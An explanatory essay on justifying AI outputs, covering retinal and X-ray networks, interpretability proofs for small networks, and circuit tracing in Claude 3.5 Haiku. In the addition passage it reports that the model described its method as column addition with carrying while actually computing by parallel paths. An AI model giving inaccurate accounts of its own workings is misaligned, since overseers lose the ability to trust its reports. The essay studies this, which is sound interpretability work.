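A patient's medical record can justify the claim "this patient is male," but we lack an argument for it from the photograph. That lack matters more for predictions that nobody can look up. Poplin and colleagues also trained a network to predict which patients would have a major cardiac event within five years. It scored 0.70, about the same as the 0.72 of a standard risk calculator. We can check one of its forecasts only by waiting to see whether the patient has such an event.

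### What the heat maps showed

To find out which parts of the retina mattered, Poplin and colleagues made heat maps, which colour the areas of an image that most influence a network. They showed three ophthalmologists 100 maps for each trait, shuffled together, without saying which trait each map was for. The ophthalmologists agreed that 78% of the maps for sex highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and 71% highlighted blood vessels. They also found nonspecific highlighting in 50% of the maps for sex and 99% of those for body-mass index.

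These maps came from separate, smaller networks that were less accurate than the ones that scored 0.97. The best networks may have used other cues.

A heat map also shows only a location. The optic disc might matter because of its size, its colour or the sharpness of its edge, and the map looks the same in each case. A doctor who is told that the network relied on the disc learns a little about how it computed its answer, but gains no reason to think that this patient is male.

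### Turning the maps into measurements

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used heat maps only as a source of hypotheses. They trained their own network, which scored 0.66 on one set of new photographs and 0.73 on another. They also used the network to alter photographs so that it would classify them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick tubes resembling blood vessels, and their optic discs became more prominent.

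The researchers used these pictures to list 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes. They measured all 14 in 100 new photographs, and nine were statistically significant. They then measured those nine in another 400 photographs and confirmed five. In men's eyes, the vessels had a greater total length, more branches and more junctions, and covered more of the upper quarter on the side nearer the temple. The area around the optic disc was also darker.

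The second test ruled out some differences that had looked convincing. In the first 100 photographs, men's optic discs were larger by 0.7 standard deviations, but in the next 400 the difference shrank to 0.1 and was no longer significant. No difference in the disc itself was confirmed, although the disc was one of the main areas highlighted in the heat maps.

The surviving differences are small. Men's eyes had 349 vessel junctions on average and women's had 333, with a standard deviation of about 55 in each group. If the counts follow a bell curve, someone shown one man's eye and one woman's who guessed that the eye with more junctions was the man's would be right about 58% of the time.

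Delavari and colleagues then tested whether people could use the differences. They showed 100 pairs of photographs to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images, and asked them to pick the man's in each pair. Both groups scored close to chance. After about 15 minutes of training (a short presentation and 50 practice pairs with feedback), both got about 66% right. The ophthalmologists' years of experience gave them no advantage.

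These percentages can be compared directly with an AUC because the task was to choose between a man's eye and a woman's. The comparison is still rough, since the studies used different photographs.

| Judge | Chance of picking the man's photograph | Share of the way from guessing to 97% |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists before training | 51.6% | 3% |
| Ophthalmologists after training | 65.9% | 34% |
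| Delavari and colleagues' network, better result | 72.8% | 49% |
| Formula using measured features | 77.9% | 59% |
| Poplin and colleagues' networks | 97% | 100% |

The formula comes from earlier work by Yamashita and colleagues on young adults, which *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* summarises. It combines measurements that eye doctors already knew how to make, such as the angles of the vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it. Delavari and colleagues object that the earlier study tested about 40 measurements without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the differences in single measurements may be due to chance. This objection applies less to the combined score, because the formula predicted each person's sex after being fitted to data from everyone else.

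The named features therefore recover between a third and three fifths of the best networks' advantage over guessing. Delavari and colleagues note that their trainees did about as well as their own network, which is consistent with people having learnt all they could from it. But Ipek Oruc, who supervised the study, said in Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) that the 66% indicates there are more differences to discover. Both could be right, because Poplin and colleagues had about 540 times as many training images and their networks may have learnt much more.

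It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the five features. If they were independent, a judge who measured them perfectly and combined them optimally would be right about 65% of the time. But four of the five describe the same blood vessels, so the real limit is probably lower. The trainees may have picked up other cues from the practice pairs. A group that practised with feedback but never heard about the features would have helped to answer this.

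### Race in chest X-rays

Radiologists generally believe that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to do it, using patients' self-reported race as the label. The researchers regard race as a social category, and they limited the chest X-ray study to Asian, Black and white patients. The networks scored 0.97 to 0.99 on new patients from the dataset they had trained on, and 0.91 to 0.98 on X-rays from other datasets.

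The researchers then tested possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predict race from body-mass index alone | Up to 0.55 |
| Disease | Predict race from diagnoses alone | Up to 0.61 |
| Several known differences together | Predict race from age, sex, disease and body size | Up to 0.65 |
| Bone density | Clip the brightest parts of the X-ray | 0.94–0.96 |
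| Areas highlighted by heat maps | Cover those areas | 0.67 or more |

Low scores in the first three rows count against an explanation, because they show that the information can't account for most of the networks' accuracy. In the fourth row, a high score counts against the explanation, because the network still performed well without the brightest areas. However, Gichoya and colleagues couldn't confirm that they had removed every trace of bone. The last row suggests that the heat maps marked only part of the signal.

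The networks could also detect the signal in severely degraded images. In most cases, they were almost as accurate with a ninth of the X-ray as with the whole. They still performed well after a filter had removed the broad shapes, even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the image was an X-ray.

When the researchers trained a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases, it scored only 0.75, so disease may contribute more than the second row suggests. But balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, and a smaller training set could also have lowered the score.

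Gichoya and colleagues doubted that the networks relied on local differences in how hospitals image patients, because the networks could recognize race across hospitals and when trained on images from a single type of equipment. But settings can vary from patient to patient on the same machine. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) traced part of this ability to how the images were taken. Reducing the influence of these factors reduced underdiagnosis bias, the tendency of diagnostic networks to miss disease more often in some groups of patients.

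The cue in the filtered images is still unidentified. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated whether it lies in the shades of grey rather than the anatomy. Taking two X-rays of the same person with different settings could separate some of these possibilities. If the network's answer changed, it must have been relying partly on the settings.

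### Reasons that nobody has found yet

When an argument is missing, people may not have discovered it yet, or there may be none they could use. Sorting day-old chicks by sex is an example of the first case. The skill was thought to take years to learn, and professional sorters seemed to rely on trained intuition. According to Delavari and colleagues, Biederman and Shiffrar then identified a simple distinguishing feature and explained it to novices, who quickly performed as well as the professionals.

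The retina may have no single feature of this kind, only many weak ones. About 80 independent features, each as informative as the number of vessel junctions, would be enough to reach 97%. An argument from 80 measurements would be tedious to check but stable, since a few wrong measurements would hardly change the conclusion.

The signal might instead consist of many thousands of faint, unnamed patterns that mean nothing to a doctor individually. The only reason to believe they indicate a man would be that they have done so in past photographs, so the reading would remain in the track-record grade.

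Researchers could look for evidence by limiting how many measured features a formula may use, finding the best formula for each limit, and testing it on new patients. If accuracy reached 97% with a few dozen features, they would have found the argument. If it levelled off at 80% even with thousands, that would be some evidence that doctors' existing vocabulary doesn't contain the cue. It couldn't prove that no argument exists, because the next feature might be one nobody had thought to measure, as with the chicks.

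Nobody seems to have done this for the retina with as much data as Poplin and colleagues had. The progress from chance to 66% or 78% shows that people had not yet discovered some of the reasons. We can infer little from it about the rest, since the features people found first were probably the easiest to name.

### What a validation study justifies

Until someone finds those reasons, doctors have to base their trust in a network on validation studies, which compare its answers with the truth for patients who weren't in its training data. Such a study justifies trusting the network's readings of similar patients as a group. Poplin and colleagues used new patients for validation, but drew them from the same two sources as the training data, so the 0.97 is strongest as evidence about the kinds of people those two organisations photograph.

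Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild*, trained a network on 135,667 retinal photographs from a more varied clinical population, and its AUC for predicting sex was only 0.80. With equal numbers of men and women and scores that follow bell curves, about one prediction in 11 is wrong at the best cut-off when the AUC is 0.97, compared with more than one in four when it is 0.80.

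An average can also hide differences between groups of patients in one study. The networks in *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population* were less accurate for patients over 65 than for younger ones, and less accurate for Indian patients than for Malay and Chinese patients. A doctor with a 70-year-old Indian patient should care more about the networks' results for people like him than about the overall 0.94. But if she also narrows the comparison by camera, eye disease and so on, she soon has too few past cases to estimate their accuracy well. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, one of the researchers, advises hospitals to train models on their own data whenever they have enough.

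If a network reads an X-ray partly from hidden cues such as the machine's settings, its past accuracy may not hold when the hospital changes those settings, and nobody who looks at the images will know why. Gichoya and colleagues warn that diagnostic networks may also use their ability to recognise race in ways that worsen care for some patients. A network could do this and still have good average accuracy.

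Even a relevant validation study, like the parcel company's record of engine forecasts, supports the readings only in general. To justify a single reading, the doctor needs evidence about that patient, which may come from outside the image. *Promises and challenges of artificial intelligence in haematological diagnostics* describes networks that have linked the appearance of cells to particular gene mutations in blood cancers. If a network reports such a mutation, a laboratory can test the patient's DNA for it. A positive result justifies the network's answer even if nobody learns which features of the cells the network used.

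### An ageing signal and its confirmation

Researchers have also begun to use a network's output as a biomarker, a measurable sign of a person's health. *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images*, a preprint from 2025, uses a network that estimates a person's age from a photograph of the retina. The "retinal age gap" is this estimate minus the person's real age, so a 60-year-old whose age the network estimates as 65 has a gap of five years.

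The gap was associated with cognitive performance, dementia, cancer, later cardiovascular disease and death from any cause, which would not be expected if it were only the network's error. The researchers also searched the whole genome and found associations with genes related to longevity, metabolism and age-related eye disease. In women, both the genetic results and the network's heat maps suggested a larger role for the blood vessels of the retina.

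This is much stronger confirmation than another accurate estimate of age would be, because the network did not learn to predict these outcomes. It still doesn't identify what makes a retina look old. The gap may partly reflect smoking or high blood pressure, which doctors can measure directly and which Poplin and colleagues' networks could also detect to some extent. The association holds across many people, so it gives a 60-year-old with a gap of five years a reason to think that his risk may be raised, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with his eyes or his heart.

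## Small networks whose workings can be proved

A validation study covers only patients similar to those studied, but a proof that a network is right on every possible input would justify all its answers. Such a proof requires an exact definition of a right answer, which nobody can give for forged signatures, and reasoning about the network itself. An explanation of the network's computation can then become part of the justification. Researchers have come close to such a proof for a few tiny networks that do simple mathematical tasks.

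### Addition on a circle

On a clock, 9 + 5 is 2, because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add in the same way with the numbers 0 to 112, so that 60 + 70 is 130 − 113, or 17. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs and failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all of the others right, so it had learnt some general method.

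The researchers worked out the method from the network's weights. The network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and finds the answer whose angle matches the total. In one version of the calculation, each unit is 14/113 of a full turn. The number 60 becomes 840/113 turns, which leaves 49/113 after the whole turns are dropped, and 70 leaves 76/113. These add up to 125/113, which leaves 12/113. The answer 17 becomes 238/113 turns, which also leaves 12/113.

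The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between the two angles, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for a difference of half a turn. But the angle for 25 is 11/113 of a turn, so 25 scores 0.998, almost as much as 17. The network therefore repeats the calculation with units of 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn. With the 35/113 unit, the angle for 25 is nearly half a turn off and scores −0.99. If all five scores counted equally, 17 would total 5 and 25 would total about 1.4.

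Nanda and colleagues tested this account and found that the numbers inside the network rose and fell in regular cycles, as it predicts. Of the 512 neurons in the middle layer, 433 mostly followed just one of the five frequencies, and replacing their outputs with simple formulas had no effect on accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made its predictions clearly worse, while removing everything else cut the loss (the measure of error used in training) by 70%.

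This is strong evidence about how the network adds, but the formulas are approximations, so it doesn't prove that every sum is right. It also describes what enters and leaves the middle layer, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains that step for a related type of network, using 59 numbers instead of 113. The researchers found that each neuron in effect computes the area of a thin rectangle, and that the rectangles together approximate the area under a curve. Calculus gives the exact area, which is proportional to the cosine score the network needs. The widths of the rectangles and the steepness of the curve limit how far the approximation can be off, so the researchers could bound the layer's error without trying every pair of numbers.

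### Short proofs and weak guarantees

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied how much an explanation of how a network works helps in proving how well it performs. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average and all worked in much the same way. A mechanism called attention gives each number in the list a weight, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number. The network then copies the number with the most weight. For the list 5, 12, 41, 40, the 41 gets about 3.4 times the weight of the 40, and the other two get almost none.

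The researchers wrote 102 programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights, and proved mathematically that the programs never overstate the network's accuracy. They measured each proof's length by the number of operations its program performs.

| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
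| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |
| A cruder approximation of one part of the network | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The true accuracy is the same in every row, and only what the proof can establish about it changes.

The first proof runs the network on all 16.8 million lists of four numbers and counts the right answers. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy, but someone could carry it out without knowing anything about attention. It also soon becomes impossible as the lists get longer. The researchers could feasibly do it only for lists of up to four numbers, and with 20 numbers there would be about 10³⁶ lists.

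The second proof uses the network's structure. To cover the list 5, 12, 41, 40, the program checks simpler lists with the same largest and last numbers, such as 5, 5, 41, 40 and 12, 12, 41, 40. If the network is right on all the simpler lists, a theorem about this type of network guarantees that it is right on the original. The program also reuses intermediate results, which saves far more work than just checking fewer lists would.

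Shorter proofs check fewer cases and must use the worst case for the rest. For example, the worst list for one part of the network might have 10 as its largest number, while the worst list for another part might have 50. A crude proof adds these two worst cases together, even though no list can have both as its largest number. A better way of separating the parts avoids much of this and accounts for the difference between 34.9% and 70.2%.

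### Small errors that add up

The researchers could not explain part of each network, and they treated that part as noise. Each piece of noise was small, but a proof must allow for all the pieces pushing in the same direction. For example, 10,000 errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to around 100, but they could add up to 10,000. The network calculates attention by multiplying several tables of weights. When Gross and colleagues replaced each table with a simple approximation and assumed the worst about the remainders, the resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, too large for the proof to guarantee anything useful.

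Multiplying out the tables would show that the errors mostly cancel, but a short proof is supposed to avoid that work. The researchers suspect that there is often no short, human-readable explanation for why such errors don't build up from one layer to the next.

The strength of a guarantee can also help in comparing two explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) examines networks that combine operations such as rearrangements of a set of objects. For one network, a proof based on the study's own explanation guaranteed 100% accuracy, while a proof based on a rival explanation guaranteed 0%. This shows that the rival, as used in that proof, doesn't account for the network's success. The rival could still be true, since a cleverer proof based on it might guarantee a higher accuracy.

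### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded and that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, wants explanations that are less strict than proofs. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. Nobody has proved that 3 makes up 10% of the digits of π, but if it made up 11%, mathematicians would expect to find out why. A trained network's accuracy is a similar coincidence, because almost any other weights would perform far worse.

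The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), by Eric Neyman, turns this into a precise conjecture about circuits. The circuits take in 3*n* bits and put out 3*n* bits, and they are reversible, which means that different inputs always give different outputs. A circuit has the striking property if no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros. According to the conjecture, there is a checking program that runs in polynomial time, receives a circuit and a string of advice, and meets two conditions:

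- For every circuit with the property, there is some advice, of length polynomial in the circuit's size, that makes the program accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes the program accept.

A circuit that scrambles its input thoroughly is very unlikely to have this property by chance. Let *n* be 10, so that about a million inputs end in ten zeros. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The chance that none does is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. But a circuit that simply flips every bit has the property, because it always turns ten zeros at the end into ten ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some structure like this that short advice can describe.

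The program can accept advice that doesn't prove the circuit has the property. Suppose a circuit leaves the first ten bits alone and thoroughly scrambles the other 20. The first ten bits no longer matter, which leaves 1,024 different cases. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that ends in ten zeros, so the chance that none does rises to about 37%. The program has to accept the circuits of this kind that have the property. If the untouched bits are the only structure in those circuits, it will also accept many that lack the property. The advice explains why the property would be unsurprising, which is what the Center means by a heuristic explanation.

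If the program instead had to reject every circuit that lacks the property, any advice it accepted would prove that the circuit has the property. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, which roughly means that whenever a search through exponentially many possibilities finds nothing, there is a short proof that nothing is there. Most complexity theorists doubt that. The weaker version avoids this problem because the program may make mistakes on a small share of random circuits.

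### Evidence for and against

The evidence for the conjecture is thin. In a comment, Neyman reported experiments in which small circuits with the property had very obvious structure. That is encouraging, but small circuits have little room for obscure structure. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) argues that, given a plausible extra assumption, even a weak version of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. The weak version is therefore more valuable if true, but also riskier to believe, because a counterexample to a strong version would count against the weak one too.

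Some coincidences happen by chance. Jacob Hilton, also of the Center, pointed out that ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance, around ten should occur for no reason. The conjecture therefore needs a property so unlikely that chance can't account for it even across all possible circuits. For large *n*, the property's probability shrinks much faster than the number of circuits grows. But nobody can rule out that a single circuit has the property by luck, so Neyman thinks the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics.

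It might also be true for an uninteresting reason. An earlier version concerned circuits that output 1 on every input, which a program could have recognised well enough by trying a few random inputs, without any explanation. The Center would revise the current version if somebody found a similar trick.

Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that good advice exists, and finding that advice could be as hard as factoring RSA-2048. The advice also only has to be accepted by a program. The Center thinks it unsafe to assume that the structures that matter for safety will be understandable, so it doesn't aim for explanations that people can understand.

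### Ten weights, 32 and 432

The Alignment Research Center tests its idea of explanation on trained networks by trying to calculate their accuracy from their weights, without running them on examples. It calls the result a mechanistic estimate. Its *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights that other researchers can try to explain. The Center has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read the list one number at a time and update a few neurons after each one.

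| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. An ideal version of the smallest network finds it with two neurons. One ends up with the second number minus the first, the other with the first minus the second, and any negative result becomes zero. For 3 and 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, so the network picks the first number. The trained network does nearly the same, but its weights are slightly unbalanced, so it fails when the two numbers are almost equal. From the size of the imbalance, the researchers calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate they measured.

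The researchers also test whether an explanation is complete, using a method they call surprise accounting. They score each fact that the explanation takes from the weights in bits, where a fact scores n bits if it is as unlikely as n coin tosses all landing heads. For example, the fact that a weight is positive scores one bit, because a random weight would be positive half the time. The total for the smallest network's explanation is about 40 bits. The researchers think training plausibly had to select the weights about that strictly for the network to work so well, which would leave nothing more to explain.

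The researchers could describe five of the 16 neurons in the network with 432 weights. After the network reads 3, 7, 5 and 9, one neuron holds roughly 7, the maximum before the latest number, and another holds roughly 2, the amount by which the 9 raised the maximum. Other neurons track what the maximum would be without one particular number. This helps because removing the largest number makes the second-largest the maximum. The researchers used the same idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand, which is 99% accurate.

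Most of the other 11 neurons are densely connected, and nobody has matched them to parts of the hand-built network. The approximations for the first five also contain errors that grow as the analysis proceeds, as they did for Gross and colleagues. The Center has therefore set a challenge to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights at least as well as random testing does with the same amount of computation. Volunteers have since described more of the network, but none seems to have met the challenge.

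Random testing is hard to beat for estimating the network's accuracy. Running the network on 10,000 random lists would give its accuracy to within about 0.4 percentage points. But random tests usually miss very rare failures. A calculation from the weights might catch them, which is largely why the Center cares about explanations.

### Estimates without samples

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center made outperforming random testing its main goal, as it explains in *Competing with sampling*. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues achieved this for one class of networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the averages of the neurons' outputs, how those outputs vary together, and finer details of their distribution. On networks with four hidden layers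 of 256 neurons, the method beat random testing over a wide range of amounts of computation, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events.

These networks have about 330,000 weights, hundreds of times as many as any in AlgZoo, but the weights are random and untrained, so the networks contain no learnt structure to explain. The method also becomes less accurate as networks get deeper, and extending it to trained networks is an open problem.

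Other researchers have tried to automate the proofs, which Gross and colleagues had to design by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how, in principle, any crosscoder could yield a proof about its network. A crosscoder is a tool that describes the numbers in many layers of a network as combinations of a limited set of features. At each layer, the proof multiplies the possible error from the previous layer by the most that the layer could magnify it, then adds the layer's own error. For a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories, this method gave meaningful limits on the error within some single layers but not for the whole model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, also verify language models one layer at a time because their methods don't yet scale to a full model.

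### Models a billion times larger

A model a billion times the size of the one the Center could not fully explain would have 432 billion weights, a realistic size for a large language model. No one could check such a model by brute force, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it would have about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. A short proof would need an explanation of nearly everything the model does, with errors small enough that the proof still holds after they compound over dozens of layers. The Center argues that researchers who hope to fully understand language models should first be able to explain the AlgZoo models easily, since language models can do the same tasks.

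That is a reasonable test of current methods, but it doesn't show that explaining the larger model would be a billion times harder. The estimates for random networks improve as the layers get wider, so some narrow networks may be unusually hard to explain for their size. The failure at 432 weights also doesn't show that no explanation exists, since only a few people have looked for one.

A proof about the network also matters little for answers that people can check without looking inside it, such as George Brett's sport. It would matter most where there is no separate argument for each answer, as with the retinal photographs. But in those cases nobody can write down exactly what makes an answer right.

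For a language model, researchers could replace "right" with something they can define, such as how well the model predicts its training text. A complete explanation would then show why the model predicts well, but it wouldn't show that the predicted sentences are true, because a model can also predict a false sentence well if people often write it.

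## What can be traced inside a large language model

Researchers who study large commercial models settle for much less than a proof. They try to trace some of the steps that led to a single word of output, then test whether changing those steps changes the word. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One of their examples is a sum anyone can check, so readers can easily compare how the model got the answer with what would justify it.

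### How the model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers that 36 + 59 is 95. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model computes this sum along parallel paths. One path estimates the total by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives about 92. Another adds only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get the sum's last digit, 5. The model combines the two results to get 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

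When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. They also traced how the model produced 95 in this longer conversation, and found the same parallel paths.

The reply is a valid justification, because anyone who learnt column addition can check each step, and together the steps prove that 95 is right. But it misdescribes how the model computed the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learnt to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learnt to add by a different process that gave it no insight into its own method.

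A person could also justify the answer using the model's real method. Since 59 is one less than 60, the sum of 36 and 59 is just under 96, and its last digit is 5, so it must be 95. This works because the person knows how close her estimate is. If she had estimated 92 and could be off by 10, the answer could also be 85. Training made the network's estimate close enough, but the trace doesn't prove that it always will be.

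### From features to a graph

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how the team got round this by training a second network to imitate the model's neurons with a much larger set of units, called features. The method has six steps:

1. Train the features. Together they have to reproduce the output of the neurons in every layer, and a penalty discourages them from being active many at a time. The largest set for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token.
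2. Label the features. Researchers read passages in which a feature is active and look at which next words it makes more likely.
3. Run the model on one prompt and record the active features. Wherever they fail to reproduce the neurons' output, add an error term to make up the difference. Keep the model's attention, which moves information between words, exactly as it was in this run.
4. Calculate how much each feature contributes directly to each later feature and to the output.
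5. Remove whatever has little effect on the output, and group features that play similar roles. The removal typically leaves a tenth of the features and error terms, and loses about a fifth of what the full set explained.
6. Suppress a group of features in the original model, and check whether the output changes as expected.

The result of the first five steps is an attribution graph, a diagram of what contributed to one token of output. For step 4, a feature's contribution is its activity multiplied by the weight of its connection to the later feature. The contributions add up, so the total input to feature *t* is

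*h*ₜ = Σ *a*ₛ*w*ₛₜ,

where *a*ₛ is the activity of an earlier feature or error term *s*, *w*ₛₜ is the weight of the connection, and the sum covers everything that feeds into *t*. The feature becomes active if this total passes a threshold.

The formula helps explain the path for last digits. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 5 and receives 3 if the first number ends in 6 and another 3 if the second ends in 9. It activates only when both are true, so it works like one entry in an addition table. The researchers found many such lookup features.

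A feature could not detect "the total is 5" directly from the two numbers. Its input would have to exceed its activation threshold for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so the inputs for the two sums together would exceed twice the threshold. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so their inputs would also exceed twice the threshold together, and at least one of them would wrongly activate the feature. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, which the lookup features provide.

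Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing parts of it. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the path for size stayed mostly intact and the model confidently answered 98, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2. The tests confirmed that the paths are separate, as the graph showed, but the graph did not predict every detail.

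The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no sum. In one list of references, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998, which shows that it uses the feature for citations as well as for written sums.

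In another example, the traced steps do resemble a justification. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A person can check both steps in an atlas. But the graph also connects Dallas directly to Austin, so the model partly relied on an association that skips the step through Texas.

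### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify precisely. They counted a prompt if they felt they had learnt something from its graph about how the model produced its output. They had no fixed standard for this, and even in the successful cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

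One of their published examples gives only partial insight into the model's reasoning. They described a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and asked what else a doctor should ask him about. The model suggested chest pain. In the graph, his symptoms activated features for heart failure. These features contributed to the suggestion, as did features for a sudden blockage of blood to the heart. Asking about chest pain is useful because the answer helps to distinguish the two conditions. But the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis, and that comparison is what would justify the question.

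The method usually fails on prompts longer than about a hundred tokens, on long chains of internal steps and on obscure names. It also fails when the important step happens in attention. For example, when asked what year the Second World War ended, the model chose option B, 1945. The graph shows that the model took the letter B from the list of options, but not how it recognised 1945 as the right year. Researchers have since extended the graphs to cover attention, but many questions about attention are still open.

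The figure of a quarter is also one team's estimate for one model. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for this kind of research, people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs. This makes it less likely that the graphs are a quirk of one company's software, but it doesn't show how often they would be informative on a random sample of questions. Reading one graph can take a researcher more than an hour, so a large sample would take a lot of time to study.

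The researchers chose the prompts, which were mostly short. Some did not test knowledge, because they asked for rhyming verse or for help that the model should refuse. The results therefore do not show that people understand a quarter of what the model knows.

A graph can also help explain a wrong answer. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. By default, the model has active features that lead it to decline a question. Another group of features, normally active when the model knows the answer, suppresses them. Karpathy's name weakly activated this second group, although the model could not correctly name one of his papers. When the researchers suppressed the group strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The tracing succeeded, but it did not give people a justification for a correct answer.

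Conversely, a correct answer, such as George Brett's sport, may have an excellent justification but no readable graph. The quarter therefore doesn't measure coverage and can't be converted into a figure that does. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the research, acknowledges that developers don't understand how their models do most of what they do.

### What the features leave out

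Error terms in a graph represent activity that the features don't reproduce. They influence later features and the output, but researchers can't label them or trace what caused them. In one case, researchers scrambled the spelling and capitalization of a request for malicious software, and the model refused it. Almost everything in the graph above the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace what caused the refusal. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* argues that error terms often account for a substantial share of the influence in a graph, especially when the prompt is complex or unusual.

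Ameisen and colleagues measured the gap in several ways, partly on a smaller research model with 18 layers.

| Measure | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Activity that the features failed to reproduce (normalised error) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| The same | 18-layer model | 11.5% |
| Most likely next word unchanged when features replace the neurons | 18-layer model | 50% |
| Influence on the output that runs from the prompt through features alone | One example graph | 61% |
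| Important inputs that come from features or the prompt, with credit for partial explanations | The same graph | 80% |

The second and third rows describe the same set of features. Errors in early layers affect later ones, so even an error of 11.5% changed the most likely next word half the time. The test left out words that the original model predicted with more than 80% confidence, so the most likely word would probably change less often on easy text. Attribution graphs avoid these changes by adding the error terms, which restore the model's exact output without explaining it.

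Sparse autoencoders, an older and simpler tool, describe the activity at one point in a model instead of imitating what its neurons do. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet for *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Each accounted for at least 65% of the variation in activity at that point. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) measured how much worse a model performs without the unexplained part. When the researchers passed GPT-4's activity through an autoencoder with 16 million features, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The unexplained part evidently contains much of what makes a large model better than a smaller one.

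Even features that reproduce a model's activity well can misrepresent how it arises. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* takes the type of feature used in the Haiku study and tests it on a small artificial model whose workings the researchers already knew. The features represented a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps that gave the same behaviour. The penalty on using many features encouraged this, because the single-step version needs fewer. In the Dallas example, such an error would hide the Texas step and show only a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. The researchers found preliminary signs of the same problem in real language models.

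That is why the tests on the original model matter. The change from Austin to Sacramento is good evidence that Texas is a real intermediate step, even if other parts of the graph are wrong. But the tests are coarse because they usually suppress whole groups of features. Ameisen and colleagues could predict the effects reasonably well a few layers later, but much less well after many layers.

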